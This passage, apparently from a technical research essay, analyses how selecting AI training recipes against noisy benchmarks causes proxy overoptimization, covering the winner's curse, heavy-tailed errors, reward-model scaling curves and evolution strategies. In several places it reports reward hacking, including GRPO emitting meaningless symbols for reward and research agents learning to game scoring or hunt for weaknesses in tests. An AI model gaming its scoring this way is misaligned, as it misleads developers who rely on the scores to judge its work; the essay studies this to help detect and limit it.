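To correct for this, Smith and Winkler combine each score with the developer's prior expectation. Here, a measured gain of $g$ points implies an expected true effect of $g/2 - 1$, so the developer should require a gain of more than two points. If the noise were half as large, the required gain would fall to half a point. Karpathy's loop was evidently less noisy than this example, because its gains carried over to a larger model.

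Noise in the current recipe's score may instead lead the developer to reject a real improvement. If the developer accepted the recipe because of a lucky run and never measures it again, the next candidate has to beat an inflated score.

A second measurement can be disappointing even if no agent gamed the test. *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?* (Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, 2022) separates the bias created by selection from optimism already present in the estimates. In 5,610 decisions on transport projects, total costs exceeded the estimates by $2.77 billion. Only about 24% of the overrun came from general optimism, and selection explained the rest. Selection's share tends to grow with the number of options. If every estimate is half a standard deviation too high, selection causes none of the disappointment with one option and 75% of it with ten.

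### What happens to the target

Animal breeders have long needed to predict how selecting for one trait will change another. They call the change in the second trait the *correlated response*. *Genetic Parameters of Methane Emission, Feed Efficiency, Feeding Behaviour, and Growth Traits*, for example, used a standard formula to predict how selecting cattle by methane emissions would change their feed intake and growth.

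The formula carries over to recipes. Let $\rho$ be the correlation, across candidates, between a change's true effect on the proxy and its effect on the target. Let $a = \sigma_T/\sqrt{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_E^2}$ be the accuracy of the measurement, meaning the correlation between true effects and measured scores. If the noise has nothing to do with the target, the correlation between the measured score and the target is $\rho a$. The expected change in the target is then

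$$\mu_G + \rho\,a\,i_N\,\sigma_G,$$

where $\mu_G$ is the average candidate's effect on the target and $\sigma_G$ is the standard deviation of those effects.

In the ten-candidate example, $a$ is 0.71, so $a\,i_N$ is 1.09. If the average candidate leaves the target unchanged, the target improves by 0.33 of its own standard deviations when the correlation is +0.3 and falls by 0.22 when it is −0.2. The measured score rises by 2.18 points in both cases, so it can't be used to tell whether the target improved or fell.

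If one standard deviation of the target is also worth one point, the proxy-target gap in the first case is 1.85 points. Luck accounts for 1.09 points, which will disappear when the developer measures the winner again. The other 0.76 is a real improvement in the proxy without a matching improvement in the target. Rerunning the same benchmark will not remove it, and only measuring the target can reveal it.

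These are averages, and a single round is much less predictable. The chosen change still harms the target about 37% of the time when the correlation is +0.3, and about 59% of the time when it is −0.2. A developer who watched the target for only a few rounds could easily misjudge which case applied.

The correlation is also hard to measure. Even with perfect measurements of both quantities, an estimate of $\rho$ has a standard error of about 0.1 with 100 candidates and nearly 0.2 with 30. The candidates also have to be the kind of edits the loop proposes, because a benchmark might track usefulness well across released models, which differ greatly in size and training data, but poorly across small edits to one recipe.

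As N grows, the winner on the proxy becomes less likely to be the best candidate for the target. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* explains that for any imperfect correlation, the probability that one candidate ranks first on both measures eventually approaches $1/N$, the same as picking at random. With a positive correlation and normal distributions, the winner's expected effect on the target still grows with N, even though some other candidate would almost certainly have been better.

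Selection on the proxy does not remove the average effect $\mu_G$, so it has to be considered separately. If edits make a model slightly less honest on average and the proxy is unrelated to honesty, accepted edits will do the same. The recipe then gets worse even though selection has put no pressure on honesty, and accepting more such edits over later generations would worsen it further.

### Candidates that resemble one another

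An agent often proposes variations on one idea, such as ten slightly different learning rates. Suppose any two candidates' effects have a correlation of $r$. Each effect can then be written as a part that the whole batch shares plus a part of its own, whose standard deviation is $\sqrt{1-r}$ times the total. Selection can only choose among the individual parts, so the expected gain is

$$\sqrt{1-r}\;i_N\,\sigma.$$

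Owen and Steck showed how to derive the moments of order statistics for equally correlated normal variables from those for independent ones (*Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, 1962).

When candidates are correlated at $r = 0.5$, the best of 100 gains $1.77\sigma$, compared with $2.51\sigma$ if they were independent. The best of 16 independent candidates would gain the same amount, so the *effective N* is 16. At $r = 0.9$, the best of 100 gains less than the best of three independent candidates. Counting experiments can therefore greatly overstate the selection pressure a loop exerts if the agent keeps returning to the same idea.

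The $\sigma$ in this formula is the standard deviation across all the candidates that the agent might propose on different occasions. A developer who calculates the standard deviation within one batch has already left out the variation that candidates in a batch share, and should not apply the factor $\sqrt{1-r}$ again.

Shared noise, by contrast, is helpful. If every candidate answers the same test questions, an unusually easy set raises all the scores and does not affect the choice. In Smith and Winkler's example, two options are equally good, and each one's estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the chosen option's estimate is too high 75% of the time. If the errors always coincide, it is too high only half the time and correct on average. Testing the current recipe on the same questions as its challengers reduces noise in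 the same way.

### When errors are not normal

With normal errors, harder selection on the measured score always brings some real improvement in the proxy. This can fail if errors are *heavy-tailed*, which means that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied a score $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is an independent error. Here $V$ stands for the target itself, so $X$ includes every way in which the proxy is wrong about it. They proved that if $X$ has a sufficiently heavy tail and $V$ a sufficiently lighter one, then

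$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V \mid U \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V].$$

In other words, as the acceptance bar $t$ rises without limit, accepted candidates become no better on average than candidates chosen at random.

Selecting for a very high score favors true value more strongly when the probability of an error falls quickly with its size. If errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, an error above 3 is about 43 times as likely as one above 4, so a candidate with one extra point of true value is much more likely to reach a high threshold. If the probability of an error above $x$ instead falls as $1/x^3$, an error above 98 is only 6% more likely than one above 100, so two extra points of true value hardly help a candidate reach 100. Almost every candidate that reaches 100 does so because of a huge error, and its true value is close to average.

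Kwa and colleagues also proved the opposite result for errors with very light tails. If the errors are independent of $V$ and $V$ has no upper limit, the expected true value of accepted candidates grows without limit as the acceptance threshold rises.

Both theorems concern an infinitely high bar, but real rounds have perhaps ten or a hundred candidates. At that scale, the result depends mainly on how likely a batch is to contain even one extreme error. In the earlier example with equal spreads of one point, let the true effects be effects on the target. Suppose that one candidate in 100 also triggers a scoring bug, which inflates its score by a huge and highly variable amount unrelated to its merit. Whenever a batch contains such candidates, the one with the most inflated score wins.

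With ten candidates, the bug appears in about 10% of batches and lowers the expected true gain only from 1.09 points to 0.98. With 100, it appears in 63% of batches and lowers the gain from 1.77 points to 0.65. With 1,000, it is almost certain to appear, and the gain is practically zero. The best batch size here is between 20 and 25. As a rough rule, heavy tails matter once N times the probability of an extreme error is no longer much smaller than one. A bug that affected one edit in 1,000 would have had about an even chance of appearing in Karpathy's 700 experiments, which is a good reason to examine any edit whose gain looks too large.

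The reward models Kwa and colleagues tested showed no clear signs of heavy tails. Starling, a 7-billion-parameter model, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 passages written by a chat model, and a search for text it would overrate found only modest rewards. This is weak evidence about recipe selection, where the errors include software bugs and agents that find ways around a test.

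Light-tailed errors don't guarantee that harder selection keeps helping either, because errors may depend on merit. Kwa and colleagues described a score that is correct on average at every level of merit but noisy only for candidates within one standard deviation of average merit. Extremely high scores then come almost entirely from these mediocre candidates. They put the limit of the winners' expected merit at zero. It should be one standard deviation above average, because the best of the mediocre candidates need the smallest errors to reach a high score, but their conclusion that harder selection stops helping still holds.

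One defence is to select less sharply. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) analysed a rule that chooses each candidate with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is its score converted to a rank between 0 and 1. Setting $\beta$ to zero makes the choice random, and a very large $\beta$ reproduces best-of-N. The paper found that the softer rule reduced overoptimization, especially with a poor proxy. With 100 candidates and $\beta = 5$, the top-ranked candidate is chosen only about 5% of the time, however inflated its score. But the selection intensity is about 1.1 instead of 2.5, so a developer with a trustworthy proxy would lose more than half of the gain.

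## Measured overoptimization curves for best-of-N and reinforcement learning

Measuring how far a proxy drifts from its target requires measuring the target too, at many levels of optimization. If the target is human judgement, this takes an enormous number of human labels. In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided the expense by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treating its scores as the truth. Such a *gold reward model* can score any number of answers cheaply, which makes the gap between proxy and target measurable.

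### The 2022 experiment

The experiment used GPT-3 models that OpenAI had fine-tuned on human demonstrations of instruction following. A model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the answer that the gold model scored higher was always labeled as preferred. This produced 100,000 synthetic comparisons. The researchers held back a tenth for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

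They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter model's answers against each proxy, using best-of-N sampling and, separately, reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning used *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much each update changes the model. With both methods, the average gold score rose at first but later fell while the proxy score kept rising, which is called *overoptimization*.

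One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy scored "A sponge" highest among 10 answers and a sentence about a tornado highest among 100. From the first answer to the second, the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 and the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Scores on single prompts are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

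### Two formulas and their peaks

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, in nats. Gao and colleagues found that the following formulas fit the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\ln d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between methods and depend on the proxy. The researchers found the formulas by trying various shapes, not by deriving them, so it matters that the best-of-N formula also predicted data that wasn't used to choose it. They chose it using data up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it predicted the later results well up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning formula also extrapolated well from low KL to high, but it cannot be right near zero KL, where its slope is infinite.

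Each curve peaks where its derivative is zero. For best-of-N the derivative is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, and for reinforcement learning it is $\alpha - \beta - \beta\ln d$.

| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| $d$ at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Gold gain at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| $d$ at which the gain is gone | $\alpha/\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |
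| KL at that point, relative to the peak | 4 times | 7.4 times |

(A caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum gold score for best-of-N, but it is the position of the maximum.)

The best-of-N curve looks steep when plotted against $d$ but is very flat when plotted against the number of samples. Suppose a proxy's peak lies at 4 nats, which takes about 147 samples. By the formula, the best of 10 samples achieves 83% of the peak gain, the best of 35 achieves 96%, the best of 1,000 achieves 95%, and the best of 60,000 achieves 66%. The gain would fall to zero at 16 nats, or about 24 million samples.

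The margin is much smaller with a worse proxy. If the peak lies at 1 nat, six samples reach it and 147 undo the entire gain. Whether a round with 100 candidates is safe therefore depends far more on the proxy than on the number of candidates.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Gao and colleagues interpreted the two constants using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 classification of Goodhart's law into four variants.

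*Regressional* Goodhart occurs when the proxy equals the target plus independent noise. If the target and the noise are both normally distributed, the target gains a fixed fraction of what the proxy gains, the same shrinkage as in the winner's curse. That fraction is positive, so this kind of noise cannot explain a falling gold score.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimization reaches cases where the proxy no longer tracks the target. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons that trained a reward model, the model may keep rewarding length even after extra words start making answers worse.

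Gao and colleagues attributed $\beta$ mostly to extremal effects. The proxy score grows roughly linearly with $d$, and they took the gap between that line's slope and the smaller $\alpha$ as the regressional loss. This reading is plausible, but the experiment never varied noise and the unfamiliarity of outputs separately, and a straight line did not fit the proxy scores very well. Heavy-tailed noise could also produce a peak in the target score, since Kwa and colleagues proved that it can eventually cancel the whole gain. However, it would return the target score to its starting level, and the fitted curves continue below that level.

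In *causal* Goodhart, the proxy relies on a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. The resulting curve would look much like the one for regressional Goodhart. *Adversarial* Goodhart requires a model that deliberately manipulates the proxy, which the researchers thought their models were too weak to do.

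### What moves the peak

Larger proxies were more robust. For best-of-N, both constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ worked for every size, and only $\beta$ fell as the proxy grew. The peak's location depends exponentially on $1/\beta$, so a small change in $\beta$ moves it a long way. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the peak is at 7.4 nats. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.4 moves it to 20 nats and raises the peak gain by about a third.

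More training data also helped once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons left the gold score unchanged, while training on 8,000 different ones improved it substantially.

The size of the model being optimized had little effect on overoptimization. A 6-billion-parameter model started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This is surprising because a more capable model might be expected to exploit the proxy faster. The evidence is thin, since it covers only two model sizes.

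### Is selection gentler than reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N, both to reach its best gold score and to overoptimize. The KL of best-of-N grows only with $\ln N$. Each reinforcement-learning update starts from the model that the last update produced, and in these runs KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

Most of the difference between best-of-N and reinforcement learning disappears when they are compared at equal proxy scores. Reinforcement learning at first needed a somewhat larger rise in the proxy score to match best-of-N's gold score, but it later reached a higher peak gold score.

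Based on this experiment, a developer who raises a reward model's score by a given amount should expect broadly similar harm from best-of-N and reinforcement learning. But best-of-N becomes impractical long before reinforcement learning does, because doubling $d$ quadruples the KL, which raises the required number of samples to roughly the fourth power. That limit protects a developer who uses best-of-N once, but not one who makes the winner the new starting point and selects again.

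The comparison also concerns choosing answers from one fixed model. The experiment did not include accept-or-reject selection of training changes, which chooses training recipes.

Equal proxy scores don't guarantee equal gold scores either. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tested an algorithm that held the proxy score near a fixed threshold during training. The gold score kept changing, which a developer monitoring only the proxy would have missed.

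Best-of-N uses only the proxy's ranking of the answers, while reinforcement learning also responds to the size of the differences between their scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-N, yet can do worse in reinforcement learning than a less accurate one. A benchmark that works well for choosing between finished models may therefore be a poor training signal.

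The same difference affects unwanted traits. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Best-of-N multiplies the probability of each answer by $Nu^{N-1}$, where $u$ is the answer's rank on the proxy from 0 to 1. At N = 100, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes 37 times as likely, while one at the 90th percentile almost disappears. A trait therefore becomes more common if it is overrepresented among the highest-scoring answers. Under weak reinforcement learning, the change in a trait depends approximately on its covariance with the reward over all answers. In principle, a form of flattery that usually scores badly but appears in a few top answers could become less common under weak reinforcement learning and more common under best-of-100.

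In the 2022 experiment, adding the usual KL penalty to reinforcement learning had much the same effect as stopping early. It limited how far KL increased but did not raise the gold score at any given KL. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might be sensitive to their settings.

A KL penalty can also fail completely if the reward has a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues proved that a model can then reach an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL, by rarely producing an extremely overrated answer. They did not find this problem in the reward model they examined. The most overrated text they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

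### Which results held up

Later studies found the same rise and fall, including with open models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 1.3 billion. They reproduced the effects of proxy size and data. But with best-of-N, they found overoptimization hard to see even at N = 12,500 until they deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons. Human annotators disagree at least that often, so the noisy version is arguably more realistic. The difference between the clean and noisy results still shows how much the position of the peak depends on the proxy.

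The decline also appears when the target is real correctness. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), language models judged the answers of a model in training. The model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, improved at first but fell with longer training, while the judges' scores continued to rise.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, tried to prove that the best-of-N curve changes direction at most once, so that the target can only improve steadily, decline steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They state the theorem for any bounded target, but it fails for some. For example, suppose that answers at proxy rank $u$ have an average quality of $1.08u - 1.92u^2 + u^3$. Under best-of-N the average of $u^k$ is $N/(N+k)$, so expected quality rises from 0.150 at N = 1 to 0.160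 at N = 2, falls to 0.151 at N = 10, and then climbs again. The conclusion does hold if quality changes direction at most once as proxy rank increases, which includes the most familiar kind of flawed proxy, one that works well except at the top. But a developer who sees quality fall can't be sure that it won't recover at larger N.

The evidence for the exact formulas is weaker than the evidence for the general shape. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied *direct preference optimization* and related methods, which train a model on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and measured quality by GPT-4's preferences. Quality again rose and then fell as KL increased, and runs with loose KL limits often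 peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The 2022 reinforcement-learning formula fitted well, but a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-N formula, fitted about equally well. The logarithm in the reinforcement-learning formula may therefore be only a convenient fit.

In the same study, the 1-billion-parameter model overoptimized almost immediately and the largest model did so much less, whereas in the 2022 results model size hardly affected overoptimization. The two findings may be compatible, because in direct preference optimization the model being trained also serves as its own implicit reward model, so enlarging it improves the proxy too.

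It also looks doubtful that two proxies with equal error on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimization, although Gao and colleagues found weak evidence for this in 2022. Coste and colleagues trained five proxies that differed only in their random seeds. The one with the highest error did not overoptimize under best-of-N, while others with lower error did. The differences in error were small, but they did not predict which proxies would overoptimize.

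*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) clarifies the effect of data. It used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and varied the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000. With N as large as 8,192, the highest gain in gold reward grew roughly as $\sqrt{\ln M}$. An idealized version of reinforcement learning, simulated by reweighting sampled answers rather than training a model, gave the same pattern. For the smallest proxies, $\ln M$ fitted about as well as its square root, but growth was slow either way.

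Their explanation is close to the mathematics of picking the best of N. If answer quality is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, then the gain from any method that spends $K$ nats cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The first limit comes from how far the model moves. The second arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the data give no information about the rest. Even a perfect learner can therefore do no better than pick the best relevant answer among those compared. This is a crude description of a reward model, which generalizes to answers it has never seen, but the fit was good. If every answer is relevant, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the second limit by little more than a third. Increasing KL divergence beyond what the data can support brings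 no further benefit and risks overoptimization.

### Combining proxies and selecting more softly

If reward models make different mistakes, combining several should make them harder to exploit. Coste and colleagues used ensembles of five and scored each answer by the lowest of the five scores, or by their average minus a penalty for disagreement. Both rules eliminated visible overoptimization in best-of-N. A plain average did not when the labels were noisy, because a single score that is far too high can still raise the average. In reinforcement learning, the two rules also needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimization. Without an ensemble, the KL penalty had to be twenty times as large, which reduced performance considerably.

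Their gold labels were synthetic, and results with human preferences were less encouraging. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models from five base models that differed only in their pretraining seed. The reward models were about equally accurate on data similar to their training data, yet two from different base models disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time. Ensembles that mixed base models were the most robust, but all their members shared some errors. Summarizers trained for factual accuracy wrote too little, and those trained for summary quality wrote too much. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* likewise found that a panel of judges made the reward smoother but did not prevent the late collapse in accuracy.

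A developer who selects training changes using several benchmarks faces the same problem. Five benchmarks offer little more protection than one if the same bad behavior raises the score on all of them.

Soft best-of-N, which sometimes picks a lower-scoring answer, also does better than ordinary best-of-N in some tests. Aminian and colleagues had a 1-billion-parameter model answer prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. When a weak reward model chose among up to 256 answers, harmlessness fell at large N, and softer selection reduced the decline. In a simulation by Khalaf and colleagues, the proxy was perfect except among the top 5% of answers, where a higher score meant lower quality. The highest-scoring of 50 answers falls in that faulty top 5% about 92% of the time. From about 50 samples upwards, well-tuned soft selection got about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N. But tuning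 the softness requires some measurements of the target, and a developer who has those could also use them to choose a better N.

### The limits of the original experiment

Gao and colleagues ran all their reported experiments in one environment, instruction-following with GPT-3 models, though they mention seeing similar curves in a question-answering system. Later replications have largely settled the concern that the curves are specific to one environment, but only for language-model answers, not for training recipes.

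The synthetic target is a more serious limitation. A gold reward model may share errors with proxies that have a similar architecture, and the measured gap does not include those shared errors. The gold model can also be wrong about what people want. In the riddle example, the best of 30,000 answers described a pothole, and the experiment counted it as a success because the gold model scored it 0.55, compared with 0.48 for the sponge. Real overoptimization could therefore begin earlier than the curves show.

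Finally, none of the models could deliberately manipulate its proxy. Gao and colleagues advised caution in extrapolating the curves, which might not hold for models that could. In Anthropic's experiments on automated research, AI agents have since learned to game the scoring. A smooth curve fitted to weaker models may not predict when a more capable one will find a way around the test.

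## Selection compared with gradient training against the same measure

Developers can put a measure in the training objective, so that gradient descent adjusts every weight to improve it, or they can leave it out of training and use it only to decide which runs to keep. Selecting among random changes to a model's weights is much weaker than training, but this is not true of selecting among training recipes.

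### Random changes to the weights

Suppose a developer wants to raise a score by changing a model's $d$ weights directly. Gradient training moves the weights along the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. The simplest form of selection tries $\lambda$ small random changes and keeps the one with the best score.

Each random change consists of $d$ independent draws from a normal distribution, multiplied by a small step size. Before that multiplication, the change has a length very close to $\sqrt d$, and its component along the gradient is a single standard normal draw. For small steps the score depends only on that component, which in the winner averages $i_\lambda$, the selection intensity for the best of $\lambda$. The angle $\theta$ between the winner and the gradient therefore satisfies

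$$\cos\theta \approx \frac{i_\lambda}{\sqrt d}.$$

A cosine of 1 means the two directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles. With 100 candidates and a billion weights, the cosine is about 0.00008, so a gradient step of the same length would raise the score about 12,600 times as much. A million candidates would increase the cosine only to 0.00015, and reaching 0.01 would take roughly $10^{21{,}700}$ candidates.

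Selection does so badly here because choosing one candidate out of 100 provides at most 6.6 bits of information. The gradient contains a separate number for each of the billion weights, and computing it takes only a few times as much computation as one evaluation.

### Thirty candidates are enough

Random search can nevertheless improve a large language model with a reasonable amount of compute. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion weights using 30 random perturbations per step. Earlier work had used 10,000 or more on models with at most a few million weights. In *Beyond the Best Guess*, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) write that the result broke a long-held assumption that the method needed thousands of perturbations per step.

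*Evolution strategies* perturb copies of a model at random, score the copies and use the scores to update the original. In this version, the update is an average of all 30 perturbations, each weighted by how many standard deviations its score lies above or below the group's mean. Copies that score below the mean get negative weights, which push the model away from them.

One test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, started at 31.2% accuracy and reached 66.8% with evolution strategies. Reinforcement learning reached at most 55.1% with the same number of scored answers, even with its settings tuned separately for each model.

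Averaging the candidates gives an update more closely aligned with the gradient than picking a winner does. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) splits the update into a part along the gradient and a part perpendicular to it. Averaging N perturbations leaves the expected part along the gradient unchanged and shrinks the perpendicular part by a factor of $\sqrt N$. With precise scores and small steps, the update's cosine with the gradient is therefore about $\sqrt{N/d}$, compared with $i_N/\sqrt d$ for the winner alone.

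| N | Cosine for the best candidate, times $\sqrt d$ | Cosine for the weighted average, times $\sqrt d$ |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 100 |

Even so, the weighted average points almost entirely in useless directions. With 7 billion weights and 30 perturbations, Dailey and colleagues calculate that the model moves about 15,000 units sideways for each unit of progress. This does little harm because most sideways movement hardly affects the score. In the simplest case, their formula for the expected gain from one update is

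$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta R] \approx \alpha\lVert g\rVert - \frac{\alpha^2}{2N}\operatorname{tr}Q,$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $\lVert g\rVert$ is the steepness of the gradient, and $\operatorname{tr}Q$ is the downward curvature of the score added up over all directions. The number of weights does not appear in it. If nearly all of the 7 billion directions are flat, the total curvature can be small, and 30 perturbations are enough to make the second term negligible. In their tests on small Sudoku puzzles, the gain per update levelled off at about that number.

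The minimum may be even lower. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) got improvements with only two perturbations per step once they stopped rescaling the scores. With two candidates, rescaling always gives weights of +1 and −1, so a score gap caused by one lucky answer changes the model as much as a large gap would.

The flatness depends on earlier training. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found that random perturbations of large pretrained models often improve them substantially on particular tasks, while good solutions are extremely rare near the starting weights of an untrained model. The dimension argument therefore works well for training from scratch but poorly for adjusting a finished model.

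### What rejection throws away

Dailey and colleagues found that evolution strategies can keep improving a model even when every perturbed copy is worse than the original. In their Sudoku runs, some copies beat the original at first. Partway through training none did, yet the original continued to improve. The perturbations were large enough that all of them did damage, but those in good directions did less, so averaging the perturbations weighted by score still improved the model.

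An accept-or-reject rule would have rejected every copy and made no further progress. Smaller perturbations produced copies that beat the original, but the differences between copies were so small that noise obscured them, and training with the weighted average was slower.

Another version of the experiment used only the best of the 30 perturbations, shrunk to the length of a normal update. The model improved, but clearly less than with the full average. The simple linear model predicts about 37% as much progress per step, because $2.04/\sqrt{30}$ is 0.37.

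A rule that keeps only the successful edits wastes most of the information from the experiments, unless the agent also learns from the scores of the failed ones.

### Does random search hack the reward less?

The best evidence comes from an experiment by Qiu and colleagues, who trained Qwen-2.5-7B to give shorter answers. The reward depended only on how closely an answer's length matched that of the shortest correct answer, so a model could score well without answering the question. They compared evolution strategies with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that scores several answers to the same prompt against one another.

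With a weak KL penalty or none, GRPO sometimes hacked the reward by producing short strings of meaningless symbols. A stronger penalty prevented this. The researchers saw no such hacking with evolution strategies, which used no KL penalty. One evolution strategies setting reached an average reward of 0.889 with a KL divergence of 0.27 from the original model, while a GRPO setting that did not hack reached 0.881 with a divergence of 1.38. The divergence was lower even though evolution strategies move the weights mostly in random directions, so a large movement in weights does not imply a large change in behavior.

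Qiu and colleagues think the explanation may be that evolution strategies optimize the average score of many slightly different models. A trick that works only at one precise setting of the weights would fail in most of them. Reinforcement learning also samples each word separately, which gives it more chances to produce, by chance, a symbol that earns a high reward.

This is plausible, but the experiment covered one model, one task and one rather crude exploit, with four runs per setting. Averaging over nearby models would not remove a flaw they all share. For example, if a benchmark favors long answers, a general tendency to write too much should survive small random changes to the weights.

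Recipe selection has a similar protection when each candidate trains from scratch, as in autoresearch. No weights carry over from the accepted candidate, so an exploit lasts only if the next training run produces it again. That should filter out exploits that arise by chance in a single run, but a recipe that reliably produces models that exploit the benchmark will pass every time.

### A gradient run inside every candidate

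Every candidate recipe includes a full run of gradient descent. The recipe's training objective determines whether that run adds to the pressure on the proxy.

Suppose a developer compares two training recipes that are identical except that the second adds thousands of practice questions in the benchmark's format. Choosing the second takes at most one bit of selection, but its gradient training then pushes the whole model towards answering that kind of question, which is very close to the proxy. The limit of $\log_2 N$ bits applies only to the choice among $N$ recipes, not to the training that follows.

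If every candidate trains on the same data with the same objective, gradient descent makes all of them more capable, and selection acts only on the remaining differences between them. Autoresearch is close to this case. Its training runs and its selection use different text, so training improves the proxy mainly by making the model better at predicting text in general.

### A few powerful settings

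The dimension argument is discouraging for a model with a billion weights, but a training recipe may have only 20 numerical settings that matter, such as the learning rate, the number of layers and the share of each dataset. If 100 candidates change all 20 by small random amounts, the best candidate's change has a cosine of about 0.5 with the direction of fastest improvement. That is thousands of times higher than for random changes to the weights, so blind selection works reasonably well in this case.

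Changing one numerical setting in the recipe can alter every weight in the trained model, so candidates' scores may vary widely. The expected gain is $i_N\sigma$, and the $\log_2 N$ limit does not restrict $\sigma$. A developer choosing among ten recipes that differ greatly can therefore raise the score more than one choosing among a million nearly identical sets of weights.

This increases the pressure per experiment, but having few settings also limits the kinds of damage it can do. Twenty numbers cannot store the answers to a large benchmark, although tuning them can exploit a broad flaw in it. An agent that can edit the code does not have this limit, because it can add a new dataset, a new objective or a special case for the test.

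### Proposals that learn from the scores

An agent that reads earlier results can use them to choose what to try next. If the 20 settings had independent, proportional effects and the scores contained no noise, the agent could calculate the gradient exactly from 21 experiments, one with the current recipe and one with a small change to each setting. It could then move all 20 settings in the best direction at once. Finding the gradient over a billion weights this way would take a billion and one experiments. Real scores are noisy and real settings interact, so the agent would need more than 21 experiments for the 20 settings, but careful experiments can still come close to gradient training over those settings.

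An agent's knowledge can replace selection. If its proposals are no better than the current recipe on average, picking the best of 100 raises the expected score by 2.5 standard deviations. If the agent learns to make proposals that are 2.5 standard deviations better on average, a single proposal gives the same expected gain, with $N = 1$ and $\log_2 N = 0$.

Aimed proposals therefore put more pressure on the proxy than the acceptance rule alone would imply. Their effect on the target depends on the agent's aim. Agents in real loops have tried to build a better model, which may improve both the proxy and the target, and have also looked for weaknesses in the scoring, which can raise the proxy alone.

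### Why the best-of-N curves do not carry over

The overoptimization experiments relate the target to the number of sampled answers. Using that relationship to predict what happens after 100 candidate recipes would be a mistake, even if a benchmark had exactly the same kinds of flaws as a reward model.

The curves assume that all N samples come independently from one fixed distribution, which isn't true of an agent's proposals, so 100 experiments do not correspond to a known point on the curve. An agent told to improve a benchmark may also look for exploits, and the peak could then come after far fewer experiments.

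Recipe selection also exerts less pressure because it makes one choice for the whole benchmark, while best-of-N makes a separate choice for each prompt. With 500 prompts and 100 answers to each, best-of-N's choices carry up to 3,300 bits in total, and a lucky answer to any prompt raises the average. Choosing among 100 recipes on the same prompts carries at most 6.6 bits. If all the recipes are equally good and each model answers every prompt once, averaging shrinks the random differences by a factor of $\sqrt{500}$, or about 22. The winning recipe then gains about 0.11 standard deviations of the score for one answer, compared with 2.5 for best-of-100. Selection favors an exploit only if it works on enough of the benchmark to raise the average.

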